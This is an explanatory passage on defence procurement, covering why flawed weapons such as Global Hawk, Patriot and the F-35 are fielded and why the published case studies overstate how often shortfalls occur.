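The argument for fielding a system quickly is strongest when troops face an immediate danger and have no better equipment. It was weaker for Global Hawk, because the U-2 was already flying. Fielding a flawed system can also reduce protection. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force took away the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and ballistic missiles often arrived too quickly for crews to ask permission. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

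### Why these cases can't show how often it happens

Governments investigate failures much more thoroughly than successes. Suppose the Pentagon fields 200 machines and 20 have a serious shortfall. If investigators study 80 per cent of the bad machines and 10 per cent of the good ones, they will publish reports on 16 bad machines and 18 good ones. Nearly half of the published cases will involve a serious shortfall, although only one in ten of the fielded machines has one.

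The record may understate shortfalls, because secrecy could keep some from ever becoming public. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot, for example, is classified. Cancelled programmes also leave little evidence of how their machines would have performed in use.

Crewed weapons also reach the field with known faults. The US Marine Corps declared its first F-35 fighters ready for combat in 2015. Almost five years later, DOT&E counted more than 800 unresolved faults across the programme. The Pentagon approved full-rate production only in 2024, after the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft. Each F-35 needs a pilot, so saving on aircrew can't explain why the services accepted it with these faults.

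For a fair estimate, analysts would have to take every crewed and uncrewed system that entered operational testing and count how often buyers fielded one that had failed. If buyers accepted failed uncrewed systems no more often than failed crewed ones, the cause would probably be something common to all procurement, such as sunk costs, urgent demands or pressure from contractors. If they accepted failed uncrewed systems more often, analysts would still have to separate the effect of personnel costs from the effect of having no crew aboard who could die when the system fails.
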